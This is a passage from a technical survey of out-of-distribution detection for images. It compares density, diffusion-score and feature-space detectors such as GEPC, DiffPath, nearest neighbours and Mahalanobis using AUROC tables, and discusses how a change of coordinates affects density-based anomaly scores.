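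EigenScore, which Javid and colleagues list among the papers of the 2026 ICLR conference, measures uncertainty about the clean image. The ideal denoiser returns only the average of the clean images that could have led to a noisy one, and the posterior covariance describes their spread. For x_t = αx + βε, it follows from the denoiser D by

Cov[x | x_t] = (β²/α) ∂D(x_t)/∂x_t

so the spread is large in directions where a small change to the noisy image strongly changes the output. EigenScore uses the largest eigenvalues of this matrix, on the argument that OOD images make them larger. The full matrix for a CIFAR-10 image would have 3,072 rows and columns, and the method estimates only the leading eigenvalues by evaluating the denoiser at slightly shifted inputs.

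GEPC, the method of Rouzoumka and colleagues, tests symmetry. A diffusion model's output determines the score s(x_t, t), an estimate of the gradient of the log-density of noisy images. If the training distribution does not change when one mirrors its images, then mirroring a noisy image should simply mirror its score. For a transformation g, GEPC computes the violation

‖g⁻¹ s(g x_t, t) − s(x_t, t)‖²

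and averages it over flips, rotations and one-pixel shifts, and over a few noise levels. It divides by the squared size of the score and calibrates the result on ID images only. The authors motivate this with a Gaussian of mean μ and variance σ² in each of d dimensions. The expected squared length of its score is d/σ² wherever the mean lies, so the length cannot reveal a shift. The violation under x → −x, averaged with the identity, is 2‖μ‖²/σ⁴, which is zero only for a centered Gaussian.

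GEPC depends on the ID data being roughly symmetric and, according to the paper, may degrade on strongly oriented data. It is therefore a little puzzling that GEPC separates CelebA perfectly from other datasets, because portraits are upright and not symmetric under a 180-degree rotation. The calibration may partly explain this result, since it can capture how large the symmetry violation normally is for a face, even when it is not small.

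### Input-space detection in 2026

Rouzoumka and colleagues compare many of these scores on 32×32-pixel images, using the same CelebA-trained diffusion model for every ID dataset. Most of the results for competing methods come from earlier papers. The table gives AUROCs, with the ID dataset named first. MSMA (2021) records the size of the score at several noise levels.

| Score | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CelebA vs SVHN | Mean of nine pairs | Network evaluations |
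|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.091 | 0.574 | 0.521 | 0.105 | 0.652 | 1,000 |
| Multi-noise reconstruction | 0.390 | 0.659 | 0.536 | 0.636 | 0.742 | 350 |
| LMD | 0.992 | 0.557 | 0.604 | 1.000 | 0.868 | 104 |
| DiffPath | 0.910 | 0.897 | 0.590 | 1.000 | 0.918 | 10 |
| GEPC | 0.842 | 0.999 | 0.554 | 1.000 | 0.908 | 16 |
| MSMA | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.615 | 0.996 | 0.928 | 10 |

The new scores have largely fixed the failure that Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2018, and they need only a small fraction of the computation that a likelihood does. Progress since 2021 is less clear, because the oldest diffusion score has the highest average. Multi-noise reconstruction still does poorly on SVHN, where LMD is almost perfect. The comparison omits EigenScore and Projection Regret.

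Some of the high figures may reflect image processing. The comparison lists 0.998 for DiffPath on CelebA against CIFAR-10, but as noted earlier, DiffPath's result on this pair depends on which set of images the experimenter resizes. Rouzoumka and colleagues shrink CelebA in their own experiments, so a borrowed figure may come from a different test than the GEPC figure below it.

Near-OOD data remain the main weakness. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, every diffusion-model score lies between 0.477 and 0.615. Two older methods do better: the complexity correction reaches 0.736 with a model trained on CIFAR-10, and an energy-based model, which learns an unnormalized density, reaches 0.830. The pixels therefore contain information about this shift that the diffusion scores do not use, though part of the difference may arise because the diffusion model was trained on faces and tested on photographs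 of animals and vehicles.

Reusing one model in this way is attractive because conventional detectors need 50,000 to 200,000 ID images and fresh training for each new domain (*Geometry over Density*, 2026). Rouzoumka and colleagues applied a model trained on LSUN photographs to satellite radar images without retraining, and its symmetry violations stayed low over open sea and rose at ships and their wakes. However, the model then works far from its training data even on ID images, where *Geometry over Density* warns that the learned score is unreliable. The diffusion scores work only if this unreliability looks different for ID and OOD images, and it looks nearly the same for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

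## What a change of space can and cannot gain

Pixel scores do poorly on near-OOD data, so many researchers score a learned representation instead. Distances between the pixel values of two images mean little, as van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, point out, and a practical alternative is to compare features that a deep network computes from the images. The argument for latent space has three premises and a conclusion:

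1. The anomalies that matter are semantic.
2. An encoder keeps an input's semantic content and drops the rest.
3. Density is easier to estimate in fewer dimensions.
4. So anomalies are easier to detect in latent space.

Each premise is true in some settings and false in others. Even where all three are true, the conclusion also requires that anomalies get codes that are rare among in-distribution data.

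### Where the premises hold

Yang, Yu and Desell's *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2025) defines an input as OOD if its true label is not one of the training labels, which builds in the first premise. This definition suits a classifier, which is bound to get such an input wrong, but not a hospital that wants to know when a scanner starts producing blurred images, because the labels stay the same. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik (2022) also object that "semantics" is hard to define rigorously. They would define the semantic features of the ID data as those missing from the distribution chosen to represent the anomalies, so nobody can identify them before choosing that distribution.

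The second premise depends on how the encoder was trained. Yang, Yu and Desell suppose that an input consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and that the training task y depends only on x₁. They model training as minimizing

I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

Here I is mutual information, the amount one variable reveals about another, and z is the representation. Any information about x₂ in z increases the first term without improving the second, so the best representation contains none. A detector that uses z therefore cannot detect any label that depends on x₂. In one of their examples, the task was to detect unfamiliar facial expressions with an encoder trained by SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to match two altered copies of the same photograph. The encoder responded only weakly to the eyebrows and mouth, and detection failed.

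Training with labels has a similar problem. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning in *Domain Feature Collapse* to a classifier whose training images all come from one domain, such as X-rays. Knowing that an image is an X-ray does not help distinguish diseases, so the ideal compressed representation omits that fact, and the classifier may accept an unrelated photograph.

Both theorems assume complete compression, which real networks may not reach. They also describe the best representation for the training distribution, but the training loss does not determine how a network responds to inputs outside that distribution. A classifier trained only on X-rays might still produce unusual features for a photograph, although its training does not ensure this.

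A VAE is trained to reconstruct pixels accurately, so a large patch of sky can affect its codes more than the small details that distinguish a cat from a dog.

The third premise is the strongest. The covariance matrix of 3,072 pixel values has about 4.7 million parameters, while that of a 100-number code has 5,050, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. But many representations still have hundreds of dimensions. A kernel density estimate places a small bump of probability on every training point. For a smooth density, doubling the sample cuts the estimate's mean squared error by about 43% in one dimension, but by only 0.5% in 512, the number of features in the next-to-last layer of ResNet-18. Järve and colleagues tried a kernel estimate on ResNet-18 features and got AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.61. The premise also does not apply to a flow, because its codes have as many dimensions as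 its inputs.

A small representation can also be easy to model because it has lost important information. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that reducing features to a few dimensions could separate two distributions by any desired amount, yet remove information needed to characterize OOD data.

### Density depends on the coordinates

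Whether anomalies get rare codes depends on what "rare" means, and a change of coordinates can change which points have low density. The formula behind a normalizing flow's likelihood shows how. If an invertible map f turns x into z = f(x), then

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

The density falls where f stretches space, so a nonlinear f can change how points rank by density. If f is linear, the Jacobian determinant is the same everywhere and the ranking stays the same. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation therefore does not affect the ranking.

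An extreme case is to map a one-dimensional variable through its own cumulative distribution function F, where F(x) is the probability of a value no greater than x. The derivative of F is the density p_X, so

p_Z(F(x)) = p_X(x) / p_X(x) = 1

For a standard Gaussian, the density at 0 is about 0.4 and the density at 4 is about 0.00013. The Gaussian's cumulative distribution function maps these points to 0.5 and 0.99997, which both have density 1. No point has low density any more, although the map is invertible and loses no information. A typicality test fails too, because every point has exactly the average log-density.

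Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, extend this to any number of dimensions by mapping each coordinate through its cumulative distribution given the coordinates before it, which makes the data uniform on a cube. They argue that whether an object is anomalous cannot depend on how someone records it, so with unlimited data and a perfect model, a detector should give the same answer in any invertible coordinates. Density thresholds and typicality tests cannot meet this standard, but a classifier can, because one can undo the change of coordinates and apply the original rule.

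They also prove that the choice of coordinates can produce almost any ranking. For any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, one can stretch the last coordinate at the rate p_X(x)/s(x) and leave the others unchanged. By the formula above, the new density at each point is then exactly s(x). If s is low on ordinary inputs and high on anomalies, a perfect density model in the new coordinates flags the ordinary inputs.

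Requiring the codes to follow a standard Gaussian, as flows and VAEs do, does not solve the problem. For two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct an invertible map that swaps the densities of any two chosen points, such as an anomaly and an ordinary input, but leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The problem remains even in a low-dimensional space whose axes are all semantic, because one can stretch those axes too.

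Le Lan and Dinh show that even ordinary pixel values, which nobody designed to defeat a detector, can mislead one. In an image they generated, nearly all pixels are shades of black spread over a cube of color values with volume 1,000. About one pixel in a thousand is white, and these pixels fill a cube of volume 1, so the two groups have the same density. Dark gray pixels are rarer still and have a tenth of that density, so a density threshold flags them and accepts the white pixels, even though the white ones stand out to a human viewer.

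These proofs assume that the ID density is positive for every possible input. If anomalies fall where the density is zero, no smooth invertible change of coordinates can hide them, because zero divided by any stretching factor is still zero. Zhang and colleagues assume that anomalies have zero density when they attribute the failures to misestimation. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise makes the density positive everywhere. In practice, deep density models also assign positive density to every input, so the choice of coordinates matters whichever side is right about the true distribution.

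### An example from particle physics

In *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) tested how much the choice of coordinates matters in searches for new particles. In their first example, a two-dimensional toy problem, the background was a standard Gaussian and the signal was the same Gaussian shifted by 1 in each coordinate. An autoencoder and a normalizing flow, both trained only on background, detected the signal reasonably well. Both methods failed when the researchers mapped each coordinate through the Gaussian cumulative distribution function, and they systematically discarded the signal when the mapping was tanh(x + 2) instead.

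A third method, a classifier trained to distinguish pure background from a mixture containing 10% signal, did equally well in all three coordinate systems. Its output estimates a ratio of two densities, and a change of coordinates divides both by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

They then turned to simulated collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, using the masses m₁ and m₂ of the two leading jets, which are sprays of particles. Physicists often take the logarithm of a mass because masses vary so widely. This changes the density to

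p̃(log m₁, log m₂) = p(m₁, m₂) · m₁ · m₂

Kasieczka and colleagues used a flow to estimate the background density in two coordinate systems, and in each they flagged the 1% of events with the lowest density. The two selections agreed on only about 20% of events, even though both coordinate systems described the same events with the same information. They conclude that no coordinate system can be identified as best in advance and recommend trying several.

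### Every space assumes something about the anomalies

As noted earlier, thresholding the density amounts to assuming that OOD inputs are uniformly distributed. Järve and colleagues prove that when this assumption holds, the threshold maximizes the AUROC. Let p_I and p_O be the densities of ID and OOD data, and define the likelihood ratio

r(x) = p_O(x) / p_I(x)

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, states that flagging the inputs with the highest r gives the highest possible true-positive rate at every false-positive rate. It therefore also gives the largest possible area under the curve, as does any strictly increasing function of r, which ranks inputs the same way. One such function is the probability that x is OOD, given that a fraction α of all inputs are:

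P(OOD | x) = 1 / (1 + (1 − α) / (α r(x)))

Suppose that p_O(x) equals a constant c wherever ID data can occur. Then r(x) = c / p_I(x), which rises as p_I(x) falls. Ranking inputs from lowest to highest ID density is the same as ranking them from highest to lowest r, so no detector has a higher AUROC than one that ranks by ID density.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the proof works whenever r is a decreasing function of p_I. For example, if the ID data are a standard Gaussian, anomalies from a wider Gaussian with the same center also qualify. A narrower Gaussian gives the opposite ranking, and Zhang and Wischik use this example to show that the failure can occur without a neural network. In one dimension, if the anomalies have a tenth of the ID data's standard deviation, a density threshold has an AUROC of 0.06.

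The same proof shows that thresholding the density in any other invertible coordinates implies an assumption about where anomalies occur, and that this assumption depends on the coordinates. By the change-of-variables formula, the density of z = f(x) is p_I(x) divided by |det ∂f/∂x|. Thresholding it is therefore a likelihood-ratio test against anomalies whose density in the original space is proportional to that determinant.

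Using raw jet masses means assuming that anomalies are as common between 100 and 200 GeV (the unit of mass in particle physics) as between 500 and 600 GeV. Using their logarithms means assuming that anomalies are as common between 100 and 200 GeV as between 300 and 600 GeV. Using the map tanh(x + 2) means assuming that anomalies cluster around −2, which explains why it fails so badly on a signal centered at 1. Using the cumulative distribution function means assuming that anomalies have the same distribution as ID data, which would make the two indistinguishable.

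Järve and colleagues hypothesize that some change of space always makes the OOD data uniform. Le Lan and Dinh's construction does this for OOD data with a positive density on a convex region, but building the map requires knowing the OOD distribution. In the new coordinates, the ID density is p_I(x)/p_O(x), so the detector is the likelihood-ratio test. Dividing by the density under a second model r in pixel space has the same effect as moving to coordinates in which r is uniform, so the likelihood ratios and compressor corrections described earlier can be seen as changes of space.

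Using an encoder that compresses its input adds the assumption that anomalies don't differ from ID data in anything the encoder discards. A threshold on the density of the codes is the best possible test if the anomalies' codes are uniformly distributed and if, among inputs with the same code, anomalies have the same distribution as ID data.

### No encoder improves the best possible test

Le Lan and Dinh's results concern invertible maps, but most encoders lose information. The data-processing inequality sets a limit for all of them. Let P and Q be the distributions of ID and OOD inputs, and let P_e and Q_e be the distributions of their codes under an encoder e. At any false-positive rate, the highest true-positive rate that a test on codes can achieve is no higher than the highest that a test on inputs can achieve. The proof is short: anyone with a test on e(x) can apply it to x by computing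 e(x) first, so every test on codes is also a test on inputs. The best AUROC obeys the same limit, and so does the divergence between the two distributions:

KL(Q_e ‖ P_e) ≤ KL(Q ‖ P)

The encoder loses no information that distinguishes anomalies from normal data if the likelihood ratio depends on x only through e(x), as it always does when e is invertible. Otherwise it loses some of that information, and for some anomalies it loses all of it. Yang, Yu and Desell cite a related theorem by Federici and colleagues (2020) that if one representation of an input contains less information about it than another, there is always some label that only the more informative representation helps to predict.

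The inequality limits the best possible test, which requires the distribution of anomalies. Real detectors don't have that distribution, so an encoder can still improve them, but only by making the ID density easier to estimate or by making the implicit assumption about anomalies more accurate.

Pretrained encoders can also help in this way without violating the inequality. DINOv2, a network that Meta trained on a large and varied collection of unlabeled images, adds no information about the image it encodes. But its training exposed it to differences between many kinds of images, so it is a better guide than pixel values to how anomalies are likely to differ from ID data.

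### A shift in one coordinate

The following example separates the effects of dimension, assumptions and lost information. Suppose the ID data follow a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, and anomalies follow the same distribution with 4 added to the first coordinate. The ID density is known exactly, so there is no estimation error. It falls with distance from the origin, so a density threshold flags the points with the largest squared norm ‖x‖².

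With d = 1, the anomaly scores higher if |4 + Z′| > |Z|, where Z and Z′ are independent standard Gaussian variables. This is true when 4 + Z′ − Z and 4 + Z′ + Z have the same sign. These two quantities are independent, and each is positive with probability Φ(4/√2) ≈ 0.998, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The AUROC is therefore 0.998² + 0.002² ≈ 0.995.

With d = 3,072, the squared norm of an ID point averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of 78. The shift adds only 16 on average. The difference between the squared norms of an anomaly and an ID point has a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of √(4d + 64) ≈ 111, so the AUROC is about Φ(16/111) ≈ 0.56. The anomaly's first coordinate is as unusual as before, but random variation in the 3,071 irrelevant coordinates hides the shift.

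The likelihood ratio is exp(4x₁ − 8), which depends only on the first coordinate. A test that knows this can ignore the others and gets Φ(4/√2) ≈ 0.998 whatever the dimension. Here are the AUROCs of several scores:

| Score | What it uses | d = 1 | d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared norm | All coordinates equally | 0.995 | 0.56 |
| Squared norm of 100 coordinates | A subset that includes the shifted one | – | 0.77 |
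| Largest absolute coordinate | One coordinate changes, but which one is unknown | 0.995 | 0.77 |
| First coordinate | The coordinate and direction of the shift | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Any score without the first coordinate | Nothing relevant | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An encoder that keeps 100 coordinates, including the shifted one, raises the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.77. This improvement comes entirely from knowing which coordinates to keep, not from working in fewer dimensions. A random choice of 100 coordinates includes the shifted one only about 3% of the time, and the average AUROC over random choices is 0.51, lower than with no encoder. One cannot identify the right coordinates from the ID data, because every coordinate has the same distribution there.

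The largest absolute coordinate works as well as the 100-coordinate encoder and does not require knowing where the shift is. It discards nothing in advance and relies only on the weaker assumption that anomalies are extreme in a single coordinate. If the same total shift were spread evenly over all 3,072 coordinates, each would move by only 0.07 and this score would be nearly useless, while the squared norm would still score 0.56.

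*Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) applies a similar idea to encoders. It estimates density in several encoders' spaces, converts each score into a p-value and uses the smallest, so an anomaly has to stand out in only one space. To avoid redundancy, it suggests adding an encoder only if its rank correlation with each of those already selected is below 0.5. Adding encoders can cover more kinds of anomaly, but it makes each test less sensitive. With three independent tests and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, each test can have a false-alarm rate of only about 1.7%. In practice the tests are not fully independent, with reported correlations between 0.17 and 0.39.

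### Feature collapse

The failure in the last row of the table occurs in real networks. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, call it feature collapse, meaning that the encoder maps OOD inputs to the same features as ID inputs. Their detector measures the distance from an input's features to the nearest class center. Training pulls ID features toward these centers, but an ordinary classification loss does not control where the features of other inputs go.

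One example of the problem has two independent standard Gaussian inputs, x₁ and x₂, and a label that is the sign of x₁ apart from occasional errors. The best classifier ignores x₂, so it treats the input (1, 1000) as ordinary even though x₂ is a thousand standard deviations from its mean. Whether this is a mistake depends on what x₂ represents. A doctor would want to know about a medical measurement that extreme, but the classifier would be right to ignore the temperature on a distant planet. The training data cannot distinguish these cases, because x₂ is irrelevant to the label in both.

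Their remedy penalizes the network when its output responds too strongly or too weakly to small changes in the input:

λ (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c(x)‖² − 1)²

K_c(x) measures how close the features of x are to the center of class c, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Penalizing only large gradients does not prevent feature collapse, because a network that gives every input the same features has a gradient of zero. The two-sided penalty, which also penalizes small gradients, worked better in the paper's experiments, but the paper's explanation for this is speculative by its own account. The gradient of a single number points in one direction, so for an image with 3,072 pixel values, the penalty leaves 3,071 perpendicular directions in which the features could still collapse.

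A stronger condition limits distances between features from both sides. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), which combines this condition with a simple Gaussian density on the features, calls it a bi-Lipschitz constraint:

K_L · d_I(x, x′) ≤ d_F(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ K_U · d_I(x, x′)

Here d_I and d_F are distances between inputs and between features. The lower bound prevents different inputs from sharing features, and the upper bound keeps the features smooth. The usual way to encourage both is to use residual layers, which compute x + g(x), and limit the size of their weights by spectral normalization. If g scales distances by at most a factor c < 1, each layer keeps at least a fraction 1 − c of the distance between two inputs. This guarantee weakens with depth, so with c = 0.5, ten layers are certain to preserve only about a thousandth of the original distance.

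Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested this remedy in 2021 on deep kernel learning, which places a Gaussian process (a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data) on top of a network's features. They prove that the training objective favors collapse, because part of it improves as the features of training points line up. They report that, for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, one such method had an AUROC of 0.498 with an unconstrained network and 0.959 with a constrained one. A second method's AUROC rose from 0.876 to 0.958. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraint, because the unconstrained network was a VGG-19 and the constrained one was a wide residual network.

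*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) also found that these constraints reduce collapse, and attributed most of the effect to the residual connections. Adding a reconstruction term to the loss, which should force the network to retain information about its input, did not prevent some features from collapsing completely. Forcing a network trained on MNIST to also encode color lowered its performance on OOD sets of colored digits, possibly because irrelevant features introduce spurious correlations.

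No such constraint can fully protect an encoder that compresses, because the encoder must give some different images the same features. The lower bound therefore cannot hold for all possible images, but it could still hold on a lower-dimensional set of realistic ones. Reversible networks avoid the problem by keeping every dimension, but they use much more memory and can be hard to train.

Yang, Kar and colleagues instead use two spaces. A nearest-neighbor test on DINOv2 features first rejects images from other domains, and a detector on the classifier's own features then checks the rest for unfamiliar classes. Adding the first test reduced the error on images from other domains in every case they tested. DINOv2 must stay unchanged, because fine-tuning it on a single domain brings the collapse back.

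The bi-Lipschitz constraint also brings back the difficulty that led researchers to latent space. Its lower bound requires features to differ whenever inputs do, as measured by a distance d_I, and *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that a suitable distance is hard to choose for high-dimensional data. If d_I is the distance between pixel values, the constraint preserves large pixel changes better than small ones, even when a small change makes an ordinary image anomalous.

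## Scoring an input by features from a separately trained encoder

To find out whether a change of space helps in practice, one can run the same kind of detector in both spaces. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with RealNVP, a normalizing flow made of coupling layers. They trained one flow on the pixels of each of three datasets and another on features of the same images, which they took from EfficientNet, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. Each flow then scored the other two datasets by likelihood, with these AUROCs:

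| ID data | OOD data | Flow on pixels | Flow on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | >0.999 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | >0.999 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | >0.999 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | >0.999 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.990 | >0.999 |

On pixels, the flows almost always assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN images than to in-distribution images, as Glow had done. On features, the in-distribution data had the higher average likelihood in every pair of datasets. CIFAR-10 against SVHN was still the weakest result, at 0.733, compared with 0.912 for the PNG correction applied to a VAE on pixels.

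Having fewer dimensions probably does not explain the improvement, because EfficientNet still represents each image with 1,792 numbers, more than half as many as the 3,072 pixel values. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained flows on two tables of particle-physics measurements, with 15 and 50 numbers per event, using either the signal or the background events as ID data. These flows had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.88 without an encoder, so the reversal does not happen with flows on every kind of data.

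The experiment is close to a controlled comparison, since the pixel flows and feature flows share the same datasets, model family, training objective and score. But the pixel flows used convolutional networks at three image scales, while the feature flows used eight coupling layers with fully connected networks, a learning rate ten times as high and batches 32 times as large. The same paper shows that changing the networks inside the coupling layers can reverse a likelihood ranking, so part of the gain may come from the architecture. The feature flows also used what EfficientNet had learned from ImageNet's labeled photographs, which the pixel flows had no access to.

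A second comparison uses an encoder trained without outside photographs. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) trained one diffusion model on CIFAR-10 pixels and another on features from a ResNet-18 classifier trained only on CIFAR-10. The pixel model gave SVHN higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10, while the feature model separated the two datasets much better. The only extra information was the CIFAR-10 labels, so an encoder can help without having seen other images. They show this comparison only in histograms, without an AUROC.

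### From features to a likelihood

Recent work has mostly replaced the flow with a diffusion model. A frozen encoder e turns every ID training image x into a feature vector z = e(x), which has 512 numbers for ResNet-18. The diffusion model learns to predict the noise added to these vectors. As with images, this prediction gives an estimate of the gradient of the log-density at every noise level. Feature vectors have no spatial layout, so a plain fully connected network can predict the noise. Ding and colleagues report a training time of about 12 minutes on one graphics card.

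The last step turns the gradients into a likelihood. They define a velocity F(z, t) that moves a feature vector along the probability-flow path described earlier, with t here running from 0 for clean features to 1 for pure noise. Following the path from z to its endpoint z(1) gives

log p(z) = log p_noise(z(1)) + ∫₀¹ ∇·F(z(t), t) dt

The first term is the Gaussian log-density of the endpoint. The integral measures how much the path stretches volume, like the determinant in a flow. For example, if the ID features have a standard deviation of 0.1 in some direction, the path must stretch that direction tenfold, which adds ln 10 ≈ 2.3 to the log-density.

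Computing the divergence ∇·F exactly takes one derivative per feature at every step of the path. Detectors instead estimate it using the identity ∇·F = E[vᵀ (∂F/∂z) v], where v is a random vector with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1. Papers call the resulting likelihood exact, though it depends on the accuracy of the network, the solver and this estimate.

Two older scores use the same features and need almost no training. The nearest-neighbor score is the distance r_k from z to the k-th closest training vector. The Mahalanobis score fits one Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ to the training features and computes

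D²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

When labels are available, the usual version fits a separate mean for each class and takes the smallest distance.

Thresholding the nearest-neighbor distance or the Mahalanobis distance is equivalent to thresholding a density estimate. A ball of radius r_k around z contains k of the N training points, and its volume in d dimensions is proportional to r_k^d, so a simple estimate of the density is proportional to k/(N r_k^d). The logarithm of this estimate is −d log r_k plus a constant, so it always decreases as the distance increases. The same is true for a Gaussian, whose log-density is −D²/2 plus a constant, where D is the Mahalanobis distance. Järve and colleagues describe nearest-neighbor and Mahalanobis detectors as proxies for density estimation. If all three scores use the same features, a difference between their AUROCs reflects how well they estimate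 and use the density.

### Small classifiers

Järve and colleagues ran this comparison on OpenOOD, using the benchmark's own ResNet-18 classifiers, each trained on the ID dataset in question. Besides the full log-likelihood, they tested the endpoint term log p_noise(z(1)) alone, because ID features should end up where Gaussian noise usually falls and OOD features may not. These are their AUROCs:

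| Score on ResNet-18 features | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 | 0.816 | 0.932 |
| Full log-likelihood | 0.873 | 0.917 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.522 | 0.638 |
| Endpoint term only | 0.894 | 0.925 | 0.759 | 0.781 | 0.591 | 0.711 |
| Gaussian, features independent | 0.692 | 0.754 | 0.705 | 0.672 | 0.709 | 0.772 |
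| Class-comparison loss | 0.877 | 0.904 | 0.795 | 0.768 | 0.809 | 0.857 |

Nearest neighbors did better than both likelihood scores in every column, though the gap is small on CIFAR-10. On near-OOD data for ImageNet-200, nearest neighbors reached 0.816 and the better likelihood score reached 0.591, so the features contained relevant information that the diffusion model did not use. A Gaussian that ignores all correlations between features also did better there than the diffusion model, and it takes under a minute to fit, compared with about 19 hours for the diffusion model.

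Järve and colleagues suspect that the model size they used for CIFAR-10 was too small for 200 classes. On CIFAR-100 they saw signs of overfitting, since test images had visibly lower likelihoods than training images. Density estimation can therefore be easier on features than on pixels and still be hard enough that the detector fails.

Dropping the volume term improved detection on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 but slightly worsened it on CIFAR-100. This partly matches what Nalisnick and colleagues found in pixel space, where the code density ranked SVHN and CIFAR-10 correctly and the volume term reversed the order. Järve and colleagues offer another explanation, that a diffusion model learns the high noise levels first. After 59 epochs the endpoint term already separated ID from OOD data, while the full likelihood did so only later.

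The score in the last row of the table uses the five classes that ResNet-18 ranks as most likely for the image. For each class, it measures how well the diffusion model predicts the noise when conditioned on that class. If L_c is the average squared error for class c, the score is the largest entry of softmax(−L), and a high value is taken to mean that the image is ID. The score is high when one class fits much better than the other four, so it resembles a classifier's confidence. Because it is not a density, its 0.809 on ImageNet-200 is not evidence that likelihood works there.

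Järve and colleagues hypothesize that likelihood fails because it is computed in pixel space, but they didn't train a pixel-space model to test this. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, their full likelihood reaches an AUROC of 0.933, while the pixel-space diffusion likelihood in Rouzoumka and colleagues' comparison reaches 0.091. The large gap suggests the hypothesis may be right, but the comparison is not controlled because the pixel-space model was trained on CelebA faces.

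### Larger encoders

Ding and colleagues compared encoders on ImageNet-1K, the standard 1,000-class version of ImageNet. The table gives the average AUROC over four OOD datasets: one of textures, one of plant and animal species, and two of general photographs. One of the general photograph datasets counts as near-OOD. Of the three scores in the table, only the Mahalanobis score uses class labels.

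| Encoder | Trained with labels | Nearest neighbors | Diffusion likelihood | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Yes | 0.925 | 0.952 | 0.960 |
| Swin | Yes | 0.922 | 0.916 | 0.922 |
| ResNet-50d | Yes | 0.897 | 0.832 | 0.883 |
| RepVGG | Yes | 0.878 | 0.820 | 0.861 |
| DeiT | Yes | 0.855 | 0.829 | 0.850 |
| BiT | Yes | 0.852 | 0.817 | 0.866 |
| DINOv2 | No | 0.931 | 0.932 | – |
| DINO | No | 0.873 | 0.872 | – |
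| MAE | No | 0.666 | 0.638 | – |

Ding and colleagues conclude that likelihood on features performs on par with the best existing methods. This is fair for their best encoder, the vision transformer ViT, where giving the diffusion model the classifier's predicted class raises its AUROC to 0.964, the highest of all the methods they tested. But with the other five encoders trained on labels, the diffusion likelihood does worse than nearest neighbors, by up to 0.065. It does worst on the three convolutional networks (ResNet-50d, RepVGG and BiT), whose features have 2,048 to 2,560 dimensions, compared with 768 for ViT. Ding and colleagues suggest that the extra dimensions call for a larger diffusion model.

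The choice of encoder matters far more than the choice of score. Among the encoders trained without labels, switching scores changes the average by at most 0.03, while switching encoders changes it by almost 0.3. MAE learns by filling in hidden patches of an image, which may lead it to encode appearance more than content. Its features reproduce the pixel-space failure on the photographs of species, with an AUROC of 0.414 for the likelihood and 0.480 for nearest neighbors. Using a learned representation is therefore not enough to prevent a reversed ranking.

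The same pattern appears in a medical test where the ID data were microscope images of tissue without tumors and the OOD data were images with tumors. With DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs, the likelihood had an AUROC of 0.613. With Uni, an encoder trained on tissue images, the likelihood reached 0.894 and nearest neighbors reached 0.884. An encoder's training therefore has to produce features that capture the relevant differences, and DINO seems to have learned little about tumors from everyday photographs.

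Better density estimation improved OOD detection when the encoder stayed the same. Ding and colleagues trained many diffusion models on DINOv2 features, choosing each model's depth, learning rate and training time at random. The models that gave held-out ID features higher likelihoods also detected OOD data better. By contrast, in the pixel-space experiment by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, a less accurate model detected OOD data better.

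### Do larger encoders make the score unimportant?

If the encoder matters most, a good enough one might make the choice of score irrelevant. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested this with three sizes of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. They compared the Mahalanobis score without labels with ReSCOPED, a score of their own that trains a small diffusion model on the features. ReSCOPED computes

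T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / (−tr ∇s(z))

where s is the estimated gradient of the log-density at one low noise level. The numerator measures how steep the log-density is and the denominator how sharply it curves. The score then flags features whose T is rare among ID data, whether high or low. In the table, each cell gives the AUROC of Mahalanobis first and ReSCOPED second. The last column averages two near-OOD datasets, SSB-hard and NINCO.

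| DINOv3 size | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 vs near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
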